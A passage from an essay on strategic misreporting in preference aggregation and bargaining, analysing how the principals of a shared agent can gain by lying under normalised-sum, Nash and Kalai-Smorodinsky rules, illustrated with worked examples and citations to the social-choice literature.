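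Random-dictator normalisation is also vulnerable, although drawing a party at random and choosing its favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. *Best utility normalisation method to date* makes this distinction. Ben could name S as his favourite, put Y just below it at 0.99 and rate M at 0.5. The agent would then expect him to choose S if the draw picked him, and S is worth nothing to Ana. This lowers her expected utility from the draw from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises her divisor from 0.4 to 0.5. Y wins with 2.60, against 2.31 for M and 2.22 for both X and S.

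### How range voting drifts towards approval voting

In range voting, voters rate each option on a fixed scale and the option with the highest total wins. Approval voting allows only two ratings, 0 and 1. When there are many strategic voters, they tend to give only the lowest and highest ratings, so range voting works like approval voting.

A single report in a large group matters only if it breaks a near-tie between the two leading options. Let u be a party's true utilities, r its reported ratings, and p_ab the chance, per point of difference in its ratings, that its report decides between options a and b. Compared with abstaining, its expected gain is

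G(r) = sum over all pairs a, b of p_ab × (r_a − r_b) × (u_a − u_b)

Collecting the terms that contain r_a shows that each extra point for option a is worth k_a, where

k_a = sum over all other options b of p_ab × (u_a − u_b)

The party's own report doesn't affect k_a. If k_a is positive, raising a's rating helps the party at a constant rate until the rating reaches 1. If k_a is negative, lowering the rating helps until it reaches 0. An intermediate rating can be among the best only if k_a is zero.

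Which options a party should approve depends on the ties it expects. If it thinks all ties equally likely, k_a is positive for every option the party likes better than its average. Ana would approve X and M, Ben would approve M and Y, and M would win. Suppose instead that M is the clear leader and X the runner-up, so ties involving M are much more likely than others. Each party should then approve whatever it prefers to M, and approve M only if it prefers M to X. Ana would approve X alone. If the runner-up were Y, she would approve both X and M. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, found that rational voters follow a simple rule and vote sincerely, meaning that nobody approves an option while rejecting one they like better.

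Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, proved that a finer scale leaves the possible equilibrium outcomes of large elections unchanged. They call a ballot extremal if it distinguishes between candidates and no mixture of other ballots can reproduce it. Two additive rules are strategically equivalent if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, the extremal ballots contain only zeros and tens, so voting on that scale is equivalent to approval voting. Cumulative voting, where each voter distributes a fixed number of points, is equivalent to plurality voting for the same reason. Nuñez and Laslier also note that Dhillon and Mertens had expected relative utilitarianism to turn into approval voting, except perhaps in very small groups.

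These results assume that one voter's report is too small to affect the tie probabilities, that the chance of changing the winner is proportional to the gap between two ratings, and that three-way ties are negligible. The equivalence between rules also assumes that all voters share the same tie probabilities.

An agent with two principals doesn't fit these assumptions, and an intermediate rating can be best there. Suppose Ben thinks Ana is equally likely to report honestly or to lie by changing only her rating of Y, to 0. He rates X at 0. If he rates M at 0.5, Y wins when Ana is honest and M wins when she lies, which gives him 0.85 on average. Rating M at 0 gives him only 0.775, because X and Y tie when Ana lies. Rating M at 1 makes M win either way and gives him 0.7. Nuñez and Laslier construct a small election in which one voter's only best ballot also includes an intermediate rating.

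Simulations suggest that voters can often benefit from voting strategically under range and approval voting. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) compared eight rules for electing one winner, using three ways of generating the voters' preferences. Range and approval voting were among the four rules most vulnerable to strategic voting. The least vulnerable was the Hare rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices.

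When exaggeration pushes a summing rule toward approval voting, the rule loses information about how strongly the parties prefer each option, which can change the result. Suppose two parties rate P at 1, Q at 0.6 and R at 0, while a third rates Q at 1, P at 0.45 and R at 0. If all three report honestly, P wins with a sum of 2.45 against 2.2 for Q. If each party instead approves the options it rates above its own average, Q wins by three approvals to two.

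In large groups such errors may largely cancel out, but an agent with three principals can't rely on this. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) showed that with enough voters and certain statistical regularities in their utilities, approval voting often finds an option with the highest or nearly the highest total utility.

Opposing exaggerations can also offset each other when the decision is a number, such as the share of a budget to save. Suppose the agent averages the shares that three people propose. Their ideal shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, so the honest average is 0.4. If everyone is strategic, the first two propose 0 and the third proposes 1, for an average of 0.33, and none of them can do better by changing their proposal. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) derives limits on how far the strategic average can be from the honest one in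 a large population. When the honest average is central enough, the possible outcomes cover a narrower range than under majority voting.

### The case for variance normalisation

Range voting encourages extreme reports because it limits each rating separately. If each report is a point with one coordinate per option, the permitted reports fill a box, and a linear quantity like G is largest at a corner, where every rating is at its minimum or maximum. Variance normalisation instead limits the sum of the squared distances from a party's average rating, so the permitted reports form a sphere, which has no corners. Quadratic voting, in which a voter pays the square of the number of votes cast, uses similar arithmetic.

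Suppose a party thinks that the reports of the others, taken together, are equally likely to point in any direction. Every pair of options then has the same tie chance p. Shift the party's true and reported utilities so that each set averages zero. With m options, the expected gain becomes

G(r) = p × m × (r₁u₁ + r₂u₂ + … + rₘuₘ)

The sum in brackets is the inner product of the reported and the true utilities. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed the length of r times the length of u, and it reaches that limit only if r is a positive multiple of u. Variance normalisation fixes the length of r, so the party does best by reporting its true utilities.

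In Ben's case, rating M at 0.5 would bring 98% of the expected gain from an honest report. Approving M and Y would bring 96%, and approving only Y would bring 76%. Under these beliefs, no lie does better than honesty, but small lies reduce the expected gain by almost nothing, so even slight knowledge of how the others will report may make one worthwhile. The derivation also assumes that Ben is one of many parties, so the formula for G is only an approximation if his report makes up a large part of the total.

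Geometric arguments for variance normalisation go back at least to *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives a version in which a party's influence is the distance between its utilities and complete indifference. Straight-line distance leads to variance normalisation, while measuring distance by the largest gap on any single option leads to range normalisation, so the choice between the two partly depends on which distance seems natural. The paper concedes that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right one.

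The same paper's main theorem starts from the effect of adding a tiny amount of weight to one party's utilities. It makes the following assumptions about what the decision-maker expects before learning the parties' utilities or the menu:

- The combined utilities follow a smooth probability distribution that rules out almost no pattern.
- Relabelling the options leaves the probabilities unchanged.
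- The chance that an option is on the menu doesn't depend on which other options are there.
- The chance that the extra weight changes the choice, divided by the amount of weight, stays within a bound whose average over all menus is finite.

Under these assumptions, a party's expected gain from a little extra weight is proportional to the variance of its utilities, so equalising the variances gives every party the same expected gain. Mean-difference normalisation instead equalises the chance of changing the choice. The theorem concerns equal influence and doesn't consider lying, but the two arguments share a calculation because, when r equals u, the inner product in the formula for G is m times the variance.

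The paper also criticises range normalisation for giving too much influence to views that sort almost all options into two widely separated groups. An approval ballot does this. If Ben rates M and Y at 1 and the others at 0, his standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible for four ratings between 0 and 1. Variance normalisation therefore lowers his weight from 2.41 to 2, while range normalisation leaves it at 1.

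### What knowledge of the other parties does

The argument for honesty fails once Ben knows what Ana will report. Under variance normalisation, Ben can again make Y win by rating M at 0.5, with 3.06 against 2.86 for X and 2.83 for M. If Ben is honest, Ana's lie from the table also makes X win, with 2.69 against 2.42 for M and 2.41 for Y.

Ben doesn't need to know Ana's exact report. Suppose he is one of many parties and thinks that M and Y are each four times as likely as X or S to be in contention, and that the chance of a tie between two options is proportional to the product of their likelihoods. If the agent counts all four options equally when it computes the variance, he does best by rating M at 0.38 and X at 0.05. These ratings would also make Y win if Ana's honest report were the only other one.

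The agent could make honesty Ben's best policy again by weighting the options by his likelihoods when it computes his mean and variance. If all parties have the same beliefs about which options are in contention, the agent can use one set of weights for everyone. But if Ana thinks X and M are the leading options, no single set of weights suits both her and Ben. People who share an agent often disagree about what the others want, and some know much more than others, so they will often lack the shared beliefs that variance normalisation requires.

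*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* considers the related worry that people may assign different prior probabilities to the options. It replies that any method of combining people's utilities already requires one fixed set of probabilities. That is a fair reply about which probabilities the agent should use in its calculation, but it doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because each party bases its report on its own beliefs.

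When parties have strong beliefs about which options can win, variance normalisation can also distort the outcome more than range normalisation does. Suppose Ana and Ben are both certain that only X and Y can win. Rating M or S anywhere but halfway between X and Y would use up some of the fixed variance and narrow the gap between X and Y. So Ana puts X at the top, Y at the bottom and the others halfway, and Ben does the reverse. All four options tie, and a random draw would choose S, the worst option for both of them, a quarter of the time. If they had slight doubts, they would rate M a little above S, and M would win narrowly. Under range normalisation, each can rate M honestly and still put X and Y at opposite extremes. M then wins with 1.3 against 1 for X and Y.

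Variance normalisation therefore makes most sense for a large group whose members know little about one another. In a household or a small partnership, where people can often guess each other's preferences, it offers little protection against lying. Range normalisation doesn't prevent lying there either, but it doesn't penalise a party for honestly rating an option outside the main contest.

### Changing preferences instead of reports

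An agent may be able to detect lies or infer utilities from behaviour that is hard to fake. Even then, a party can gain by actually acquiring the preferences it would otherwise have faked. If Ben comes to value M at only 0.5, his honest report makes Y win under range normalisation, which gives him 1 instead of 0.7 by his original utilities. An organisation could do the same by rewriting its mandate so that partial success counts for little. A person could cultivate outrage at compromises until they seem almost as bad as defeat.

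This strategy has a drawback that lying doesn't have, because Ben has to live with his new preferences. If the agent chooses M anyway, he finds it less satisfying than he would have before. The change can also make compromise no longer worthwhile. Suppose Ana truly comes to value M at 0.3 and Y at 0, while Ben truly comes to value M at 0.5 and X at 0. The coin flip between X and Y is now worth 0.5 to each, so it is better than M for Ana and just as good for Ben. The agent makes no mistake in flipping the coin by their current preferences, but by their original ones Ben is worse off and Ana is no better off.

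Caring about the other party can be a disadvantage for the same reason. Suppose the table of utilities describes only Ana's personal interests, and she comes to care about Ben's interests half as much as her own. Adding half of his utilities to hers gives 1.05 for X, 0.95 for M, 0.7 for Y and 0 for S. After range normalisation, Y wins with 1.67, against 1.60 for M and 1.1 for X, because the agent counts Ben's interests twice, through his report and through hers. The result is worse for Ana even by her new utilities, which are 0.95 for M and 0.7 for Y.

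Some people would accept this result, since Ana really does want Ben to do well and the agent has correctly added up what both of them want. But the rule gives parties a reason to become less generous before they report. The agent could ask Ana to report only her personal interests, but that would ignore part of what she cares about.

Variance normalisation removes a party's incentive to change its preferences only under the beliefs that also make honest reporting best, because the formula for G is the same whether r is a lie or a sincere new preference. An agent can also use preferences that it recorded before the parties learned which rule it would follow. That would block most deliberate changes, but it would also make the agent ignore ordinary changes of mind.

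## Choosing a bargaining rule: false reports and what they achieve

The Nash rule is scale-invariant, so Ben can't change the outcome by scaling up all his reported utilities, whereas a summing rule needs normalisation to prevent this. But he can still influence the Nash rule's choice by lying about how he values the options relative to one another. Below, the menu stays the same and S remains the threat point.

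### False shapes under the Nash rule

Ben made Y win under the range-normalised sum by rating M at 0.5 instead of 0.7. Under the Nash rule, the same lie leaves him worse off. With M at 0.5, some lotteries between X and Y score higher than M, and the one with the largest product gives a 43% chance of X and a 57% chance of Y. By Ben's true utilities, that lottery is worth 0.61, less than the 0.7 he would have got from M. If the agent can't randomise, M still wins when Ben rates it at 0.5, but he can make Y win by rating M below 1/3.

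When lotteries are possible, Ben does better by lowering his reported rating of X as well. If he reports 0.51 for M and 0 for X, the rule picks M 77% of the time and Y 23% of the time. His true payoff rises to 0.77 and Ana's falls to 0.51.

He can't push her much lower with lies of this kind, because the Nash rule guarantees each of two parties at least half of its largest possible gain, calculated from the reports. At the Nash outcome each party's effective weight is one over its gain, so the weighted gains add up to 2, and no other agreement has a larger weighted sum. If Ana's gain is g and the most she could gain is b, the agreement that gives her b has a weighted sum of at least b/g. So b/g is at most 2, which means g is at least b/2. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, credits Joel Sobel with recognizing how much this guarantee matters when parties lie.

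Ana could gain 1 from X, so she gets at least 0.5 as long as Ben admits that X is no worse for him than S. Ben can then get at most 0.775.

### Why it pays to look less averse to risk

Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide one unit of some good, and neither gets any of it without an agreement. As in the tariff example, one party's utility equals its share and the other's is the square root of its share. Ben is the second, more cautious party, and would rather have a third of the good for certain than a 50% chance of all of it. If Ben's share is t, the Nash rule maximises

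(1 − t) × √t

At an even split, one more percentage point of the good would raise Ana's gain by 2% and Ben's by only 1%, so moving some of the good from Ben to Ana increases the product. The two percentages become equal, at 1.5%, when Ana has two thirds and Ben has a third, so the rule chooses these shares if both are honest.

If Ben reports that his utility equals his share, the product becomes (1 − t) × t and he gets half. His true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.71, and Ana's falls from 0.67 to 0.5. He has only claimed to like gambles more than he does, since he prefers a larger share under both his true and reported utility functions. He gains a little less from the same claim under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, because an honest report already gets him 38%.

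Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that risk aversion is a disadvantage under both rules. A party gets more if its opponent is replaced by one with the same preferences over riskless outcomes but a more concave utility function, which flattens out faster. A party can exploit this by making itself look less risk-averse.

The theorem has an exception when an agreement might leave a party worse off than no agreement. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that a party's risk aversion can then help it. Suppose Ana and Ben have $25 each, and together they can buy something worth $100 that only one of them can own. If they draw lots for it, the winner ends up with $100 and the loser with nothing. When both value money linearly, the Nash rule gives each a 50% chance of winning. If Ben's utility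 is instead the square root of his money, keeping his $25 is worth half as much to him as having $100, compared with a quarter for Ana. The rule then maximises (p − 0.5) × (0.75 − p), where p is Ben's chance of winning, and sets p at 62.5%. As Roth and Rothblum explain, a cautious party needs better terms to accept the risk. If Ben actually values money linearly, he would therefore gain here by pretending to be cautious.

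Even without such losses, the effect of risk aversion depends on which gambles a party dislikes. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, showed that the 1981 result depends on comparing attitudes to every possible gamble. For any party, they construct another that is more averse to all gambles except those that might end in breakdown or something almost as bad, and yet gets more against every opponent. Under the Nash rule, what a party gets depends on how fast its utility rises at the proposed agreement, relative to its gain over breakdown.

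Suppose Ben's utility grows in proportion to his share up to a half and hardly at all after that. He would refuse almost any gamble that risked a half to get more. The Nash rule would give him a third against Ana if he had square-root utility, but with this utility it still gives him half. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give him only about a third, because even a small share brings him a large fraction of his maximum utility. A party that wants to look tough therefore has to know which rule the agent uses and which risks the agreement involves.

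### When both parties choose their reports

In a distortion game, each party's move is the utility function it reports. The agent applies its rule as if the reports were true, and each party judges the result by its true utility. Kıbrıs gives a small example, restated here as the division of one unit. Each party may report linear or square-root utility, and the table shows Ben's share under the Nash rule.

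| Ben's report | Ana reports linear | Ana reports square root |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Square root | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Whatever Ana reports, Ben gets more in the first row than in the second, and the same reasoning applies to her. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) establishes the general result for dividing a single good. If the agent accepts only concave utility functions, each party's dominant strategy is to report a linear one, which is the least concave. When both do so, each gets half of the good.

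The reason is short. Let u be any concave function that starts at 0. Its slope at a share t can't be steeper than its average slope up to that point, so

u′(t) / u(t) ≤ 1/t

A linear function reaches this limit at every share, so reporting one moves the Nash outcome as far in a party's favour as any concave report can, whatever the other party has submitted.

A dominant strategy makes the outcome easy to predict, but the rule still isn't strategy-proof, because Ben's dominant strategy is to lie. Ana's utility is already linear, so she can't gain by lying. Compared with honest reporting, Ben's lie moves a sixth of the good from her to him. Whether this is a bad result depends on why the agent uses the Nash rule. Someone who thinks that a nervous person shouldn't get less of a good for being nervous may prefer the equal split. But the agent then collects detailed reports about attitudes to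 risk and reaches an outcome that doesn't reflect those attitudes.

The result also depends on the agent rejecting reports that claim a taste for risk. Gómez allows them, and a coin toss decides who gets the whole good if the reports don't produce a convex set of agreements. Then no strategy is dominant. Suppose Ana reports that a share s gives her a utility of 1 − √(1 − s) instead of s. This function is convex and reaches half of its maximum only when she has three quarters of the good. Since the rule guarantees her half of her reported range, Ben can't get more than a quarter unless he forces the coin toss, which is worth no more to him than a quarter for certain. His honest report is therefore a best reply, and the two reports form an equilibrium.

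Many other equilibria exist, and in this example they can give Ben any share from a quarter to a half. A party that can commit to its report first can pick the equilibrium it prefers. Gómez thinks the restriction to concave reports is reasonable when an arbitrator runs the procedure, but not when two people bargain by themselves. A shared agent is in the arbitrator's position, so it can refuse convex reports and remove the advantage of going first. This would also prevent a party that likes risk from telling the truth.

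The range-normalised sum rewards a different lie. With honest reports, it gives Ben a quarter of the good. If he claims that his utility rises evenly until he has 99% and stays flat after that, he gets 99%, because the total is then 1.01, compared with 1 if Ana gets everything. His claim is concave and differs only slightly from Ana's honest report. Under the Nash rule, no concave report could have got him more than half, given her report.

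Under the sum rule, Ana can protect herself by claiming that half the good would fully satisfy her and that any more would be worthless. If Ben makes the same claim, they split the good equally, and neither can gain by switching to a different concave report. The Nash rule leads to the same division through nearly the opposite lie, with both parties pretending that every extra bit is as valuable as the last.

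### Several goods and the market outcome

With several goods, the parties can also lie about which bundles they prefer, and no report is best regardless of what the other party reports. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies a "distortion game" in which two parties submit concave, increasing utility functions and tie-breaking rules. It proves that any constrained equal-income competitive equilibrium for the true utilities is an equilibrium outcome of this game, for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

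We can find such an allocation by imagining that both parties have the same budget and each good has a price. Each party buys the bundle it likes best among those it can afford. The prices are right if the purchases exactly use up the supply. The equilibrium is "constrained" because neither party can plan to buy more of a good than exists.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a workshop and a van, each available for 30 hours a month. Ana's utility from w workshop hours and v van hours is w^(2/3) × v^(1/3), and Ben's is w^(1/6) × v^(1/3), so she cares more about the workshop and he cares more about the van. He is also more averse to risk. If each starts with 15 hours of both and they can swap hours one for one, Ana trades five van hours for five workshop hours, which leaves her with 20 workshop hours and 10 van hours, and Ben with 10 and 20. Both have the bundle they want at that price, so this is the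 equal-income allocation. The next table compares it with what three rules would choose from honest reports.

| Rule | Ana's hours (workshop, van) | Ben's hours (workshop, van) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, honest reports | 24, 15 | 6, 15 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, honest reports | 23, 13.5 | 7, 16.5 |
| Sum, range-normalised, honest reports | 25.3, 17.2 | 4.7, 12.8 |
| Any of the three, with equilibrium lies | 20, 10 | 10, 20 |

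To reach the last row under the Nash rule, both parties claim to value every hour equally, whether in the workshop or the van. Many divisions then give each of them 30 hours, and both name the one in the table to break the tie. Ana can't gain by changing her report. The Nash rule guarantees Ben half of his reported maximum of 60 hours, which leaves her at most 30, and she likes no bundle of 30 hours better than 20 and 10. Ben can't gain either, for the same reason. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives two parties the same guarantee, so the argument applies there too.

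The range-normalised sum doesn't have this guarantee, but Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, reached the same conclusion for it with any number of parties. The working paper, published as a journal article in 2001, also gives conditions under which these are the only allocations that can result from an equilibrium where nobody randomises between reports. In the workshop example, each party could claim that all hours are equally valuable up to a total of 30 and that further hours are worth nothing.

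The table suggests that skilled liars could make the choice between these three rules irrelevant, because all three would lead to the same outcome. That outcome depends only on which bundles the parties prefer, and not on their attitudes to risk, which account for much of the difference between the honest outcomes. It is also a reasonable outcome, because no other division would help one party without hurting the other, and since both had the same budget, each could have bought the other's bundle and chose not to.

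Sobel's theorems show that the market outcome can be an equilibrium, but the parties may not reach it. To do so, they have to settle on the right prices, and Gómez notes that Sobel's 1981 paper also contains an equilibrium with non-linear reports. The theorems also concern goods that the parties can divide as they like. Ana and Ben's original menu of X, M, Y and S contains nothing to divide or price, so they can't use the theorems to predict the outcome of their lies about it.

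Later work extended the result to more rules and more kinds of decision. Lahiri's *Fair Allocations and Distortion of Utilities* showed that equal-income allocations are again equilibrium outcomes when two parties report to a rule that picks fair allocations. Kıbrıs's *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002) covered every rule that is efficient and leaves no party worse off than it started, for any number of parties who already own the goods they bargain over. If all parties but one report linear utilities that match the market prices, each of them must get a bundle worth at least as much at those prices as the one it started with, so the remaining party, even by lying, can get only what it could have bought at them.

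Kıbrıs also proved a converse. If every party prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one, an assumption he calls interiority, then every equilibrium in linear reports leads to a market allocation. With only two parties, this holds without the assumption. He suggests that a planner could use this result by accepting only linear reports. The agent would then have less information about the parties than the bargaining rule was designed to use, but it could better predict the outcome of their lies.

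For shared facilities, the corresponding outcome is a Lindahl allocation, where each party pays its own price per unit and all want the same amount at those prices. Lies can do more damage here. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 60 cents of benefit from every dollar spent on a garden, for a total of $1.20. If both claim a benefit of only 10 cents, the agent spends nothing. Neither can fix this alone. If Ana reports a larger benefit, Ben will still pay no more than 10 cents of each dollar, so she would have to pay at least 90 cents for something worth 60 cents to her. Interiority rules out such preferences. Kıbrıs shows that without it, linear reports can leave even two parties stuck at an inefficient outcome.

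### One informed liar and one honest party

Everyone lies in a distortion game, but Stuart Armstrong's essay *Lying in negotiations* considers a single liar who faces an honest party and knows that party's utilities. An outcome is admissible if the liar could report some utility function that makes the rule choose it. The liar picks their favourite admissible outcome and reports a function that produces it. The argument applies to any rule that uses only the parties' utilities and the threat point. Fixing the threat point objectively doesn't help much, since the liar can still choose among the outcomes that remain admissible. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, these are the outcomes that both parties truly prefer to no agreement.

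Suppose Ana is honest, and Ben reports 1 for Y, −1.5 for M and −4 for X, with S still at 0. He claims to prefer no agreement to either M or X. At Y, Ana's gain is 0.2 and Ben's is 1. Moving from Y toward M or X to give Ana 0.1 more would raise her gain by 50% but, by his report, lower his by 62.5%. The product of their gains would fall, so the Nash rule picks Y for certain. Ben gets 1 instead of 0.7, and Ana gets 0.2 instead of 0.6. Any ratings of M at −1 or below and X at −3 or below would have the same effect. With Ben's reports of −1.5 and −4, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule leaves a chance of at most about 12% for anything other than Y, and lower ratings would bring that chance as close to zero as Ben likes.

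Armstrong concludes that all bargaining solutions are "maximally vulnerable to lying", but this is less serious than it sounds. The proof follows almost directly from the definition of an admissible outcome, and the harm a liar can do depends on which outcomes are admissible. Random dictatorship draws a party by fixed probabilities and then chooses that party's favourite outcome. Under this rule, the admissible outcome a liar most prefers is the one they would get by being honest.

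Some rules for dividing goods also protect honest parties. In *Sincere and sophisticated players in the envy-free allocation problem*, Velez (2012) studied rules that allocate indivisible goods and money so that, according to the reports, nobody prefers anyone else's share. An honest party therefore never envies a liar. When some parties are honest and others aren't, the liars end up with the envy-free allocations that suit them best. A party that expects the worst equilibrium loses nothing by committing to honesty.

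Ben's attack on Ana is safe only if he knows that she prefers Y to no agreement. If she rates Y at −1, no lottery is acceptable to both by their reports, so the agent stays with S and Ben gets nothing. Honesty would have got him M in either case. If he thinks there is more than a 30% chance that she rates Y at −1, he does better on average by telling the truth. The milder lie from earlier, with M at 0.51 and X at 0, avoids this risk, giving him 0.77 if Ana rates Y at 0.2 and 0.7 if she rates it at −1. Keeping Ana's utilities secret may therefore deter Ben's boldest lies but still let him gain from smaller ones.

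The attack also depends on nobody checking Ben's claims. The agent can limit the damage without discovering all of his utilities. If it can establish that he would rather have X than no agreement, for instance because he accepted similar terms last year, the guarantee of half applies again, so Ana gets at least 0.5 and Ben at most 0.775.

Ana might also lie. If Ben were honest, she could get X by rating M at −6 and Y at −10. When both tell their boldest lies, every agreement looks unacceptable to at least one of them and they are left with S, although honesty would have given them 0.6 and 0.7. This isn't an equilibrium, because either could do better by backing down. Even X, which is worth only 0.1 to Ben, is better for him than S. Each would prefer that the other back down, so again it helps to commit first.

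*Lying in negotiations* suggests four remedies:

- Use only rules that are hard to exploit, even though this gives up most of the gains from trade.
- Find out what the other party really values from its history, its reactions or, if it is a program, its code, and perhaps refuse to deal with parties that are hard to read.
- Hide your own utilities.
- Deal with many parties, so that no single lie works against all of them.

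The last of these helps Ana for the same reason secrecy does. Suppose Ben has to give one report for ten separate dealings like this one, and four of the other parties rate Y at −1. His bold lie then brings him a total of 6, while the truth brings 7 and the milder lie slightly more than 7. A reader commenting on the essay adds that people often bargain with each other repeatedly, and that a successful liar may later face more suspicion or lose a good reputation.

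Checking seems the most useful of these remedies for an agent that serves the same people for years, because the agent can compare what they report with what they have accepted before. It should first check claims that an option is worse than no agreement, since the lie that gained Ben the most relied on such claims.

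## Fixing the fallback: how parties gain by moving their threat points

All the lies in the last section left the threat point at S, which is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben. A party can also gain by moving the threat point. It can find a better alternative to agreement, make disagreement worse for the other party, or lie about how well it would do alone. In this section, Ana and Ben report honestly how they value X, M and Y, and nobody edits the menu.

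### Raising one's own fallback or lowering the other party's

Suppose Ana finds somebody else to work with and would get 0.4 if her talks with Ben failed. What she and Ben can achieve together hasn't changed, but M is now only 0.2 better for her than no agreement, so her effective weight there under the Nash rule triples from 1.67 to 5. The rule moves towards X, along the line on which Ben gets 1.6 − 1.5u when Ana gets u, and maximises

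(u − 0.4) × (1.6 − 1.5u)

The maximum is at u = 0.733, where Ben gets 0.5. The agent picks X a third of the time and M otherwise. Ana never uses her alternative, but having it raises her utility by 0.133 and lowers Ben's by 0.2.

She could instead leave her own fallback at 0 and set Ben's to −0.5, for example by arranging to cancel a lease he depends on if they don't agree. The rule then maximises u × (2.1 − 1.5u), which gives her 0.7 and Ben 0.55.

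The table adds three other rules. One of them, the egalitarian rule, picks the efficient outcome where all parties gain equally over the threat point, so it needs utilities on a common scale. Ana's payoff is listed first, then Ben's.

| Rule | Both fallbacks at 0 | Ana's at 0.4 | Ben's at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.733, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.55 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.743, 0.486 | 0.7, 0.55 |
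| Egalitarian | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.84, 0.34 |
| Sum, range-normalised over a fixed list | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7 |

Ana's alternative helps her in two ways under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. It raises the point from which the rule measures her gain, and it lowers the most Ben could get from 1 to 0.85, because she would now refuse Y.

Under the Nash rule, small changes to either fallback don't affect the outcome, because M is a corner of the frontier. To change it, Ana has to raise her own fallback above 0.133 or push Ben's below −0.2. Above 0.133, each further 0.1 on her own fallback gains her 0.05. A threat can benefit her even if carrying it out would hurt her too. If holding Ben to −0.5 would lower her own fallback by c, the Nash rule gives her 0.7 − c/2, which is more than she gets at M as long as c is below 0.2.

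Ben can respond by also finding an alternative worth 0.4. The Nash rule then selects M again, and whatever the two spent on their alternatives is wasted.

### Why reasonable rules reward these moves

Disagreement-point monotonicity requires that a party not lose when its own disagreement payoff rises and nothing else changes. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, says the best-known bargaining rules meet this requirement, and Bossert names the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules among them. Van Damme and Lang (2025), in *Two-person bargaining when the disagreement point is private information*, connect the property to the advice in the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* to improve one's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

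Monotonicity is hard to object to, because a rule without it would sometimes give Ana less when she became less dependent on Ben, which would give her a reason to hide or destroy a good alternative. But it applies whatever caused the fallback to change, including deliberate harm. If Ben's fallback gets worse, he can't gain under monotonicity, and on an efficient frontier with two parties, anything he loses goes to Ana. So an efficient two-party rule that responds to fallbacks will reward Ana both for improving her own fallback and for damaging Ben's.

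With more than two parties, a rise in one party's fallback can also benefit others. Thomson considered a stronger requirement, that only the party whose fallback improves should gain, and found that the rules don't generally meet it. Suppose one option is worth 1 to Ana and to a third party, Carla, and 0 to Ben, while another is worth 1 to Ben and 0 to the others. If all fallbacks are 0, the Nash rule picks the first option two thirds of the time. If Ana's fallback rises to 0.4, it picks that option 76% of the time, and Carla gains as much as Ana does. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) strengthens monotonicity in a similar way, requiring that every party strictly lose when anyone else's fallback rises. Together with some further axioms, this leads to weighted versions of the egalitarian rule, the rule under which Ana gained most in the table.

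The advantage of a good fallback can disappear when an agreement doesn't need everyone's consent. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) shows in a model that raising a party's disagreement value always helps it under unanimity. Under any weaker majority rule, raising that value either lowers the party's expected payoff or raises it at first and then lowers it. A party with a good fallback has to be offered more to agree, so the others tend to form a majority without it. An agent that acts on majority support therefore gives its principals less reason to improve their fallbacks, but it may leave some of them out of the deal.

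Summing rules avoid the problem more simply, by ignoring the threat point, as long as S stays out of the list that sets each party's range. But a party may not accept the result. If Ana's real alternative is worth 0.7, the sum still picks M, which gives her only 0.6, so she leaves and Ben gets 0. Both would have preferred a coin toss between M and X, worth 0.8 to her and 0.4 to him. So an agent whose principals are free to leave can't ignore their real fallbacks altogether.

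### When the parties choose their threats

In 1953, John Nash extended his bargaining theory to cases where the parties' own decisions determine the threat point. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and the Nash rule then applies to the resulting threat point. Suppose Ana and Ben can each threaten an action that would lower the other's utility by 0.5 and their own by 0.1. The next table shows what each gets from the agreement.

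| | Ben makes no threat | Ben threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes no threat | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.583, 0.713 |
| Ana threatens | 0.65, 0.625 | 0.6, 0.7 |

Each party does better by threatening, whatever the other does. If both threaten, they agree on M, just as they would if neither did, but a breakdown would leave each at −0.6 instead of 0.

The theory assumes that parties must carry out their threats, although Ana would rather not lose 0.1 to hurt Ben once the talks are over. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) quotes Nash as writing that the theory needs "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". A shared agent may well be the only available umpire, and it can decline to enforce threats. Declining doesn't help if Ana can bind herself another way, such as by signing a contract with an outsider.

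When the parties can pay each other and value every dollar equally, Nash's solution has a simple formula. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call it the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, and show that several other early theories of variable threats lead to the same payoffs. They illustrate it with two hot-dog sellers who each choose between the airport, where customers buy 40 hot dogs a day, and the beach, where they buy 100. If both choose the same place, they split its customers equally. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2.

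| | Second at the airport | Second at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First at the airport | $20, $40 | $40, $200 |
| First at the beach | $100, $80 | $50, $100 |

A seller's value is

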